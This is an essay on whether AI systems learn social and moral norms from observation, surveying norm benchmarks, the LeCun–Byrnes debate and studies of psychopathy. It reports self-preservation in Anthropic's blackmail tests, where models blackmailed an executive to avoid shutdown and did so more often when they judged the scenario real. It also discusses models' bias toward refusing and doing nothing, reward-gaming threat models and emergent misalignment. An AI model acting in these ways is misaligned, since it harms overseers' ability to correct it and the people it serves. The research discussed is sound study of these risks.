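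The researchers reduced the first figure to 0.7% by training Delphi on corrected answers to questions visitors had asked. In another version, they added ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and a procedure for resolving conflicts between the rules and Delphi's own verdicts. This version did somewhat better on trick questions, such as those about genocide for the greater good, but slightly worse on ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that examples alone are not enough, because a system that learns from people's judgements also learns their prejudices. Rawls held a similar view, that principles and particular judgements should correct each other. Jiang and colleagues also write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on how people should act.

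### Estimating what people find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale than right and wrong. They combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Their 555 American participants each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four language models estimated the average rating for every scenario. The table gives the results after rounding the models' estimates, because participants could only give whole numbers.

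| | Average error, in points | People who were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The models did very well, but the comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because people gave their own opinions while the models tried to predict the average. Suppose three people rate eating on a bus at 3, 5 and 7. A model that predicts the average, 5, has no error and beats two of the three, even though those two may know what other people think and just disagree with them.

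Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than a personal taste. This is partly convincing, since few people have a personal view on behavior such as whistling in an elevator. But a fair test would ask people to guess the average too, which the researchers suggest for future work.

GPT-4.5 estimated a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people gave it an average of 6.43, presumably because they thought of hymns and prayers. It also underrated mumbling at the movies, which considerate people do when they have to say something. All four models overrated kissing at the movies. Strimling and colleagues suspect that this error comes from books and films, which show many couples kissing in cinemas but seldom focus on the people sitting nearby. The four models tended to make errors in the same direction,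 as one would expect if they had learned from similar texts.

### Moral advice and how one asks for it

In 2025, Dillion and colleagues found that people rated moral advice from language models as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. Such ratings measure how good a piece of advice sounds on its own, not whether the model would have given the opposite advice if the person had worded the question differently.

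*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than the people in these. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. In these, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. They were also more likely to answer "no" than "yes", so rewording a question without changing its logic could reverse their advice. People showed no such preference for "no". Both biases appeared again with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and with everyday problems from a Reddit forum.

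A preference for doing nothing is hard to identify from a single answer, because doing nothing may be right in that case. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of questions about the same dilemma. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to tell him to kill it. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer the reverse. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, just to avoid acting.

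Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of 218 such pairs. Within the same family, larger models did this less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it made the opposite mistake in 23% of the pairs, choosing to act in both versions.

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The measure also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, a preference for answering "no" and a preference for inaction, because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may do better if results keep improving with model size.

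Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about how closely models agree with people don't hold up. That seems right for studies that asked each question in only one way. The objection is weaker against Strimling and colleagues' results, because the models they tested gave a number instead of choosing between labelled options.

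### How much comes from text alone

Only the first stage of a language model's training resembles observation. Developers then usually have people rate the model's answers and train it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Some also write down principles and train the model to follow them. Both methods are closer to correction and instruction. So was training on Norm Bank, because researchers had asked people for the judgements it used as labels.

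The Delphi experiment provides some evidence about the first stage. GPT-3, the 2020 model, had learned only to predict text. It scored 60.2% on Norm Bank when simply asked, but 82.8% when the prompt included up to 30 examples with answers. So few examples can't have taught it much about morality, so they must mainly have shown it what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Similarly, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on about 1,700 examples, a thousandth of Norm Bank. GPT-4 scored lower than Delphi, and Jiang and colleagues infer that general training is not enough and that machines need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-4 had to answer without any examples, while Delphi had been trained on a great many from the same source. The scores fit at least as well with the view that the models had already learned most of what they needed from text.

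Strimling and colleagues write that their models learned norms from language alone. Their experiment doesn't show this, because all four models had also been through the later stages of training. But most of the models' accuracy probably did come from text, since it is unlikely that anyone had rated their answers about belching in an elevator or doing a jigsaw puzzle in church.

Later training can also make a model's judgement worse. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot strongly preferred inaction and the answer "no". The version trained only on text and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. The evidence comes from one family of models, but it has a plausible explanation. Raters usually compare several answers to the same question. A cautious "no" looks responsible, and they don't see that the model would also have said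 "no" to the opposite question.

None of these studies isolates what training on written principles adds. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model before and after that training. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies seldom release intermediate versions of their best models.

### Knowing what matters in a scene

In all these tests, somebody had already described the situation in words, whereas a robot has to pick out the relevant facts itself. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. To get a question right, a model has to choose both the appropriate action and the reason for it. People scored 92.4% and the best model 54%. On 200 questions that the researchers had checked more carefully, the best model scored 65%.

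The researchers then read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions to see what had gone wrong. Most failures came from poor judgement about norms rather than misreading the video. In the better models, a larger share of errors came from prioritizing the wrong norm when two conflicted, which was also a common human error. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this breakdown of errors is only approximate.

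*EgoGapBench* (2026) also supports this. Researchers added a fifth option to 543 of these questions, describing something that happens in the video. The models often chose it, and their accuracy fell, whereas adding an unrelated action had no such effect. The models evidently recognised what was happening in the video, but gave it as the answer to a question about what one should do. They confused a description of conduct with a norm, as one would expect from a system that learned mainly to predict what comes next.

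*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on planning actions in a simulated world. Each of its 550 tasks gives the model a view of the scene and an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road. The model can reach the goal either by following a norm, such as using the crosswalk, or by breaking it, and the instructions don't mention the norm. On average, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of tasks but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the researchers stated the norm, the rate of following it rose to 63.8%. In tasks where the norm was to wash a used dish or return a shared object, no model ever did so unprompted. This may be partly because they were trained as assistants to do what they are asked, and the instructions didn't ask for either action.

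Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. The table gives percentages of tasks.

| Help given | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| A description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The description mentioned no norm, yet it helped almost as much as the rule, so Gemini evidently knew most of the norms already. This is compatible with EgoNormia, where most of the errors were about norms and not perception, because a person who describes a scene also selects what matters in it. If she writes that a mug on the table belongs to somebody else, the model no longer has to notice that ownership is relevant. Gemini may well have seen the mug without the description. Both results are consistent with a model that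 sees the objects and knows the norms but often fails to connect them.

The failure resembles the one in the car wash question, where models recommended walking despite having learned what a car wash is for. It may also be temporary, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all since released stronger models. None of these tests shows what a model could learn about norms from video alone, because all the models were first trained on enormous amounts of text.

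### Whose norms models learn

The people who supplied Norm Bank's judgements were mainly educated white Americans, and EgoNormia's annotators were all from the United States. Delphi correctly classified kissing on the cheek as a greeting as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

Later models were trained on far more text, but they still estimate other countries' norms poorly. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, much like those in the American study. They compared the estimates with each society's average ratings in a survey of more than 25,000 people.

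All four models underestimated the differences between societies, on average by more than half. They were also bad at telling which societies found a given behaviour more acceptable. For the typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey results was between 0.23 and 0.33. A correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies.

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences more openly when they involve vulgarity, so more of those differences end up in text. Learning from text generally works less well for norms that people rarely write about. A society's views on public kissing appear in travel guides and newspaper columns, but hardly anyone records how loudly one may talk on a bus there, because locals take it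 for granted and visitors may not notice.

Asking the models in the local language helped only a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, the models' ratings were very close to those they gave for the United States. But in the survey, the answers from at least three other societies matched these default ratings better than the Americans' answers did. The default ratings therefore resemble each model's estimate of American opinion, not specifically what Americans said. The skew extends to moral values. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those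 of people elsewhere.

Even an accurate national average would not be enough for a care home. Residents who grew up in different places or decades may disagree about the use of first names and about who should serve whom at table. A model that applies one standard to everybody will be right about most residents but will regularly offend the others.

### Testing competence instead of answers

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026 that evaluators should test models for moral competence instead of counting correct answers. A morally competent model would reach the right verdict because of the morally relevant facts. But a model may also give the right verdict on a familiar case because it has read that verdict many times.

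One way to test for this is to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Jiang and colleagues did part of this with 259 situations of varying complexity. Whenever they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction as people's, though the size of the change matched in only 74.5% of cases. Delphi looks quite competent by this measure, but its verdict also moved when somebody replaced "robot" with "cyborg", which shouldn't have mattered. A good test needs both changes that should affect the verdict and changes that shouldn't, much as the paired questions about the car wash did.

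Someone still has to decide which changes to a scene should affect the verdict. Moving it from Paris to Delhi should change the verdict on eating with the left hand but not on hitting a child. People disagree about many cases in between, and a test that set a correct verdict for each would again reward particular answers.

Lee and colleagues' pairs largely avoid this problem, because a model can pass whether it answers that the deer should live or die, as long as its answer doesn't change with the wording. But consistency is only a minimum, since a model that always answered that staff may read residents' letters would also pass.

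## Does knowing a norm make a system follow it, and should it?

A model may know that staff shouldn't read residents' letters and still open one because someone has asked it to find out when a resident's daughter is coming. It is also unclear whether a machine should follow every norm it learns, since some communities have cruel norms.

### Whether common sense would be enough

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker dismisses stories in which a powerful machine carries out an order in a disastrous way that nobody intended. For example, a machine told to keep the lounge quiet might lock all the residents in their rooms. Pinker argues that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not be so stupid. Melanie Mitchell has similarly argued that a machine could hardly be superintelligent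 and still lack common sense about what people want.

This has held up well as a prediction about misunderstandings. Any current language model can infer that someone who asks for quiet doesn't want people locked up. But the machine in the story could have locked them in without misunderstanding anything. Suppose a planner like LeCun's scores plans only by how much noise will remain, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Asking the residents to lower their voices scores 2, and locking them in scores 0. The planner's world model may correctly predict that locking them in will frighten the residents and horrify the manager, but the score counts neither effect, so the planner locks the doors.

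The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, thinks the phrase "common sense" obscures the difference between facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and norms, such as that it is bad to murder a friend and take his things. He points to intelligent sociopaths, who know the norms but are not moved by them. A good con artist probably understands what her victims want better than their friends do.

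### Byrnes's criticism of LeCun's design

In a 2022 paper, LeCun places the machine's motives in an intrinsic cost module. The module computes a single number for the machine's discomfort, and the machine acts to keep that number low over the long run. Designers hard-wire the module so that learning can't corrupt it. A second module, the critic, learns to predict future values of the number. LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost module might include pain, hunger (a low battery), curiosity, and pleasure in human company, praise and seeing people happy. He covers these in a few sentences and doesn't explain how to program them.

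Byrnes argued in 2023 that this leaves out the hardest part of making such a machine safe. Video can train the world model, but it can't determine which values to build into the intrinsic cost module. Some of the suggested drives would work against human control. If a machine is built to avoid a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to make sure they can't stop it from recharging itself.

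The social drives are meant to prevent this, but nobody knows how to write them. Byrnes guesses that LeCun might have people label video frames from 1 to 10 for whether someone nearby is happy, is praising the robot or is in pain. A network would learn to predict these labels, and designers would then freeze it and put it in the module. Byrnes points out that a robot could get a nearly perfect score by strapping people into beds with heroin drips, as long as they kept thanking it. He guesses that some failure of this general kind would be pretty likely, though he doesn't claim it would be this exact one.

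The scoring network is bound to make mistakes in situations unlike its labelled examples, and so is the critic. In most uses of machine learning, rare mistakes do little harm. A planner, however, searches for whatever scores best. Suppose one plan in a million gets a wildly favourable score by mistake. A machine that picked a plan at random would almost never choose it. A machine that compared a million independent plans would have a 63% chance of including at least one such plan, since

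1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

and it would then choose that plan because of the mistake.

The scoring network could start from a model that had already learned a great deal about people from video. This would help it recognise happiness, but the people on heroin might look happy even to a network that reads faces well. The module could also work from the world model's abstract summaries instead of the video. Byrnes thinks that would make labelling harder, because people can't easily tell what a summary represents. If a resident is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label depends on whether the summary represents the comfort or the distress. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might address the problems.

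Humans evidently have something that does this job, at least most of the time. Several of the experiments on children suggest that a child copies customs partly because she wants to belong, a wish she doesn't have to learn from the customs. Byrnes guesses that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost module would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He takes human kindness as decent evidence that a kind machine is possible. It is weaker evidence that engineers could build one, since kindness might depend on growing up with a human body among other people. He therefore wants researchers to solve this problem before they build the rest of the machine.

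### LeCun's answer

LeCun doesn't seem to have published the missing specification. In his 2026 slides, he writes that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", but doesn't explain how to write one. He mostly argues that engineers will work it out as they go. Fortune (2023) reports that he told an audience that year that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards AI would be safer to develop than jets, and that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually in many areas. In the Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) also reports that LeCun said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

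LeCun also argues, as he did in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects AI systems to work like research assistants who are cleverer than their boss but still do what the boss asks. Forlini (2026) reports his views in similar terms in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

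The point about gradual progress is right for faults that show up early. A care robot that pestered residents for praise would show its designers that something was wrong while it was still too weak to do much harm. But Byrnes is worried about faults that appear when a capable machine reaches situations nobody has tested. The point about domination is also right, but it doesn't answer the battery example, where the machine's only goal is to stay charged. Everybody agreed on what counted as a failed turbojet, but people often can't say what they would count as a failure in a machine that is supposed to care about them.

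*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for recent cases of AI agents going rogue. A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps software from affecting anything outside it. Better sandboxes would help, and designers can build them without knowing how to program social drives. But a care robot can't do its work in a sandbox, because it has to act on the people it cares for.

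Part of the disagreement is about who can assume the problem will be solved. According to Byrnes, LeCun suggested in a 2023 debate that AI poses no existential risk because people will solve the problem. Byrnes replies with a comparison to city fires, where a resident can reasonably say that fires hardly ever spread through a city, but the fire chief has to think about that risk constantly. LeCun is closer to the fire chief, because he runs a company that is trying to build this kind of AI.

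### People who know and don't seem to care

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and impulsive behaviour. Older studies found that adults with the disorder tend not to distinguish moral rules from conventions, judging it as forbidden to wear pyjamas to a restaurant as to hit the waiter. One explanation is that their weak emotions prevented them from learning right from wrong. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, proposed that they know the difference but lack the motivation to act on it.

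In a study in the Netherlands, researchers gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In seven dilemmas the harm was impersonal, such as diverting a trolley with a switch, and in 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a bridge. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and their answers did not reliably differ (*p* = 0.81). In case the psychopathic offenders were lying, the researchers also used a questionnaire to ask how important it was to keep promises or not to steal. The psychopathic offenders' scores were close to those of the other groups.

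With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas where harming one person would benefit others, these men were 20–40% more willing to cause the harm. A bigger problem is that each dilemma ended with "Would you X?", a question about what someone would do, not about what is right. If the men knew what was right but didn't care, one would expect their answers to this question to differ.

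*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* asked 102 students whether they would harm someone for a greater good and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits more often said they would do it, but were no more likely to call it acceptable. This supports the claim in the title of Cima and colleagues' paper better than their own results do, though the students were only reporting what they thought they would do. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2021) pooled 23 sets of results from 4,376 people and found a small but reliable link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. A review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, describes a study suggesting that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their grasp of society's standards and in their own standards. Their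 moral knowledge is therefore somewhat impaired, but the difference in judgement looks much too small to explain the difference in conduct.

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from psychopathy. He cites research showing that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. He suggests that sensitivity to other people's interests may be so closely connected to general intelligence that removing it from a machine would damage the machine's ability to solve problems. This is a better argument than Pinker's, because it gives a reason why a machine that understood people might also have to respond to their interests. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but thinks they live off communities that more cooperative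 people built. He may well be right, but a single manipulative machine could live off those communities too.

### Models that name the breach and commit it

Language models provide more direct evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as office assistants with access to a fictional firm's email. In one test, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then blackmailed him anyway. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't stop it.

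The researchers wrote the story so that blackmail was an obvious way out and there were few others. A model might also have treated it as fiction. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that suspecting a test can make a model look better behaved than it otherwise would.

All five models are now out of date. Newer ones may well behave better, but probably not because they have learned that blackmail is wrong, since the 2025 models already knew that. The improvement would have to come from something else, such as training that rewards good conduct. In planning tests by Zhao and colleagues, models often failed to follow a norm even when the researchers had stated it, which also suggests that knowing a norm isn't enough.

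### How examples shape conduct

What a model observes can affect how it acts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

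In a control experiment, the code was equally insecure, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the hostile answers. In the original experiment, the model had evidently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code. Similarly, three-year-olds learned different things from the same movement depending on whether the adult seemed to make it on purpose.

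A language model can acquire conduct by observation because it acts by producing text, and it learned to produce text by predicting what somebody would write. When it answers as an assistant, its predictions about what an assistant would say determine what it says. LeCun's design separates prediction from the objectives that guide action. Its world model could observe many dishonest assistants and get better at predicting them without changing the objectives its designers set. This protects those objectives from bad examples, but also means that good examples can't improve them.

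*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, tested how descriptions of AI in training text affect a model's behaviour. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding stories of bad behaviour made the models choose harmful options more often, while adding stories of good behaviour cut that rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

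These models are small, and the researchers asked them what they would do instead of observing what they did, which is also a weakness of the study of psychopathic offenders. Still, both experiments are evidence that text gives a model habits as well as facts about norms. Bad examples instill habits as easily as good ones, and a model trained only on examples has no independent way to tell the good from the bad.

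### From what people do to what one ought to do

Suppose the staff of a care home strap restless residents into their chairs every afternoon, as American nursing homes commonly did before a federal law of 1987 restricted the practice. The new assistant leaves one resident free to walk about, and two colleagues tell her off. By Malle and colleagues' definition this is a norm, because people follow it and demand that others follow it too. A robot that was good at inferring norms would learn it within days. Its reasoning might go like this:

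1. Staff here strap restless residents into their chairs.
2. Staff here scold a colleague who doesn't.
3. So I ought to strap restless residents into their chairs.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The first two lines here are about what is, and the third is about what ought to be. Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson, in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), argue that designers make this mistake when they try to give machines values just by having them learn from human behaviour.

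The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that a robot ought to do whatever the people around it do and demand. That premise is itself a moral claim, and a rather bad one, and no amount of video of the staff could support it. So the charge is fair against the proposal that a machine should absorb its community's values, as Oliveira and colleagues suggest. It doesn't apply to a system that only reports what people approve of, because such a system never draws the conclusion in the third line.

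Russell's proposal avoids the fallacy in a different way. His machine starts from the premise that it ought to realise people's preferences, and uses behaviour only to find out what those preferences are. A resident pulling at her strap is then evidence against the practice, however many staff approve of it. Designers still have to defend the premise and decide what happens when the staff's preferences conflict with hers.

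### Learning from criticism

A community's behaviour includes its arguments as well as its routines. The resident's family may complain about the straps, a nurse may refuse to fasten them, and the home may promise in its brochure to treat everybody with dignity. A learner that observed all this would find that the practice conflicts with things the same people say they believe.

Children seem able to do something like this. Railton notes that three- and four-year-olds will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or causes unnecessary harm. He suggests that machines might learn which features of a situation matter ethically much as language models learn grammar, by finding structure in many examples without being told the rules. Such a machine might infer that the staff would be outraged if somebody strapped a visitor to a chair, and that being a resident is a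 poor reason for treating someone differently.

Learning from criticism makes a machine less likely to adopt a cruel norm, but it doesn't close Hume's gap. The nurse's objection and the manager's opinion that she is being difficult are both facts about what people do, and somebody has to decide whose judgment the machine should follow. The machine would also have no criticism to learn from in a place where nobody objected. Models trained on text have an advantage here because their training data includes critics from other places and times, such as those who campaigned against restraining nursing home residents.

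### Testing whether a judgement survives approval

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, describes the problem as one of luck. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people it talked to on Twitter. Within a day it was posting abuse, and Microsoft took it down. A similar program would have seemed decent if the people who happened to talk to it had all been kind.

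Olson proposes a test based on interviews psychologists use with children. Researchers first train a system on ordinary judgements, such as that people shouldn't hit others with a bat or wear shorts to a funeral. Then they train it on the same cases with the verdicts reversed, along with invented exceptions, such as a rule that harming people is fine in a coffee shop. A good system should revise its verdict on the shorts but not on the bat. It should also be able to trace its moral verdicts to a basic principle and report when it is uncertain.

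The 2022 paper has no results. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023), by Olson and Kenneth Forbus, reported that a system with some moral prohibitions built in could still judge moral cases correctly after hostile training, while continuing to learn conventions. That shows the prohibitions worked, but not that they were the right ones. A system with a built-in rule that residents must obey staff would keep that rule just as firmly. Passing the test also depends on researchers first sorting the cases correctly into morals and conventions, and the staff with the straps might well have put their practice in the wrong group.

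### Stating the principles

The remaining option is to write the principles down. Kim and colleagues want designers to take them from moral philosophy and let the machine learn the facts by observation. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everybody with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose a carer presses the emergency buzzer to get help with a bed sooner. If all carers did this, people would stop hurrying when they heard the buzzer, and pressing it would no longer bring help sooner, so the principle forbids it. Whether people really would stop hurrying is a factual question that a machine could answer by observation.

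Another of their principles protects people's freedom to carry out their own plans. To apply it to the straps, a machine has to find out whether the resident wants to get up and whether she agreed to be strapped in. Olson similarly thinks a machine can learn from the world what hitting somebody with a bat does to them, as long as it doesn't also rely on the world to learn that harming people is wrong.

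Olson himself raises the obvious objection that principles written by a designer are also just what some person says, so the machine now relies on the authority of its programmers instead of the people around it. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society, but admits that the objection is serious. Abstract principles also leave more to interpretation. The staff could say that the straps protect residents from harm by preventing falls, and a machine whose only principle was to prevent harm might accept the straps for that reason.

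A machine can have wrong principles or misinterpret them, so how it acts when it disagrees with the people around it matters a good deal. Railton thinks machines should be able to refuse some commands, or to stop and ask for more information when they see signs of harm. If a robot refuses to fasten a strap and tells the manager why, it does little damage even if it is mistaken, for example because the resident had asked for the strap herself. Blackmailing the manager into removing the straps would be much harder to undo.
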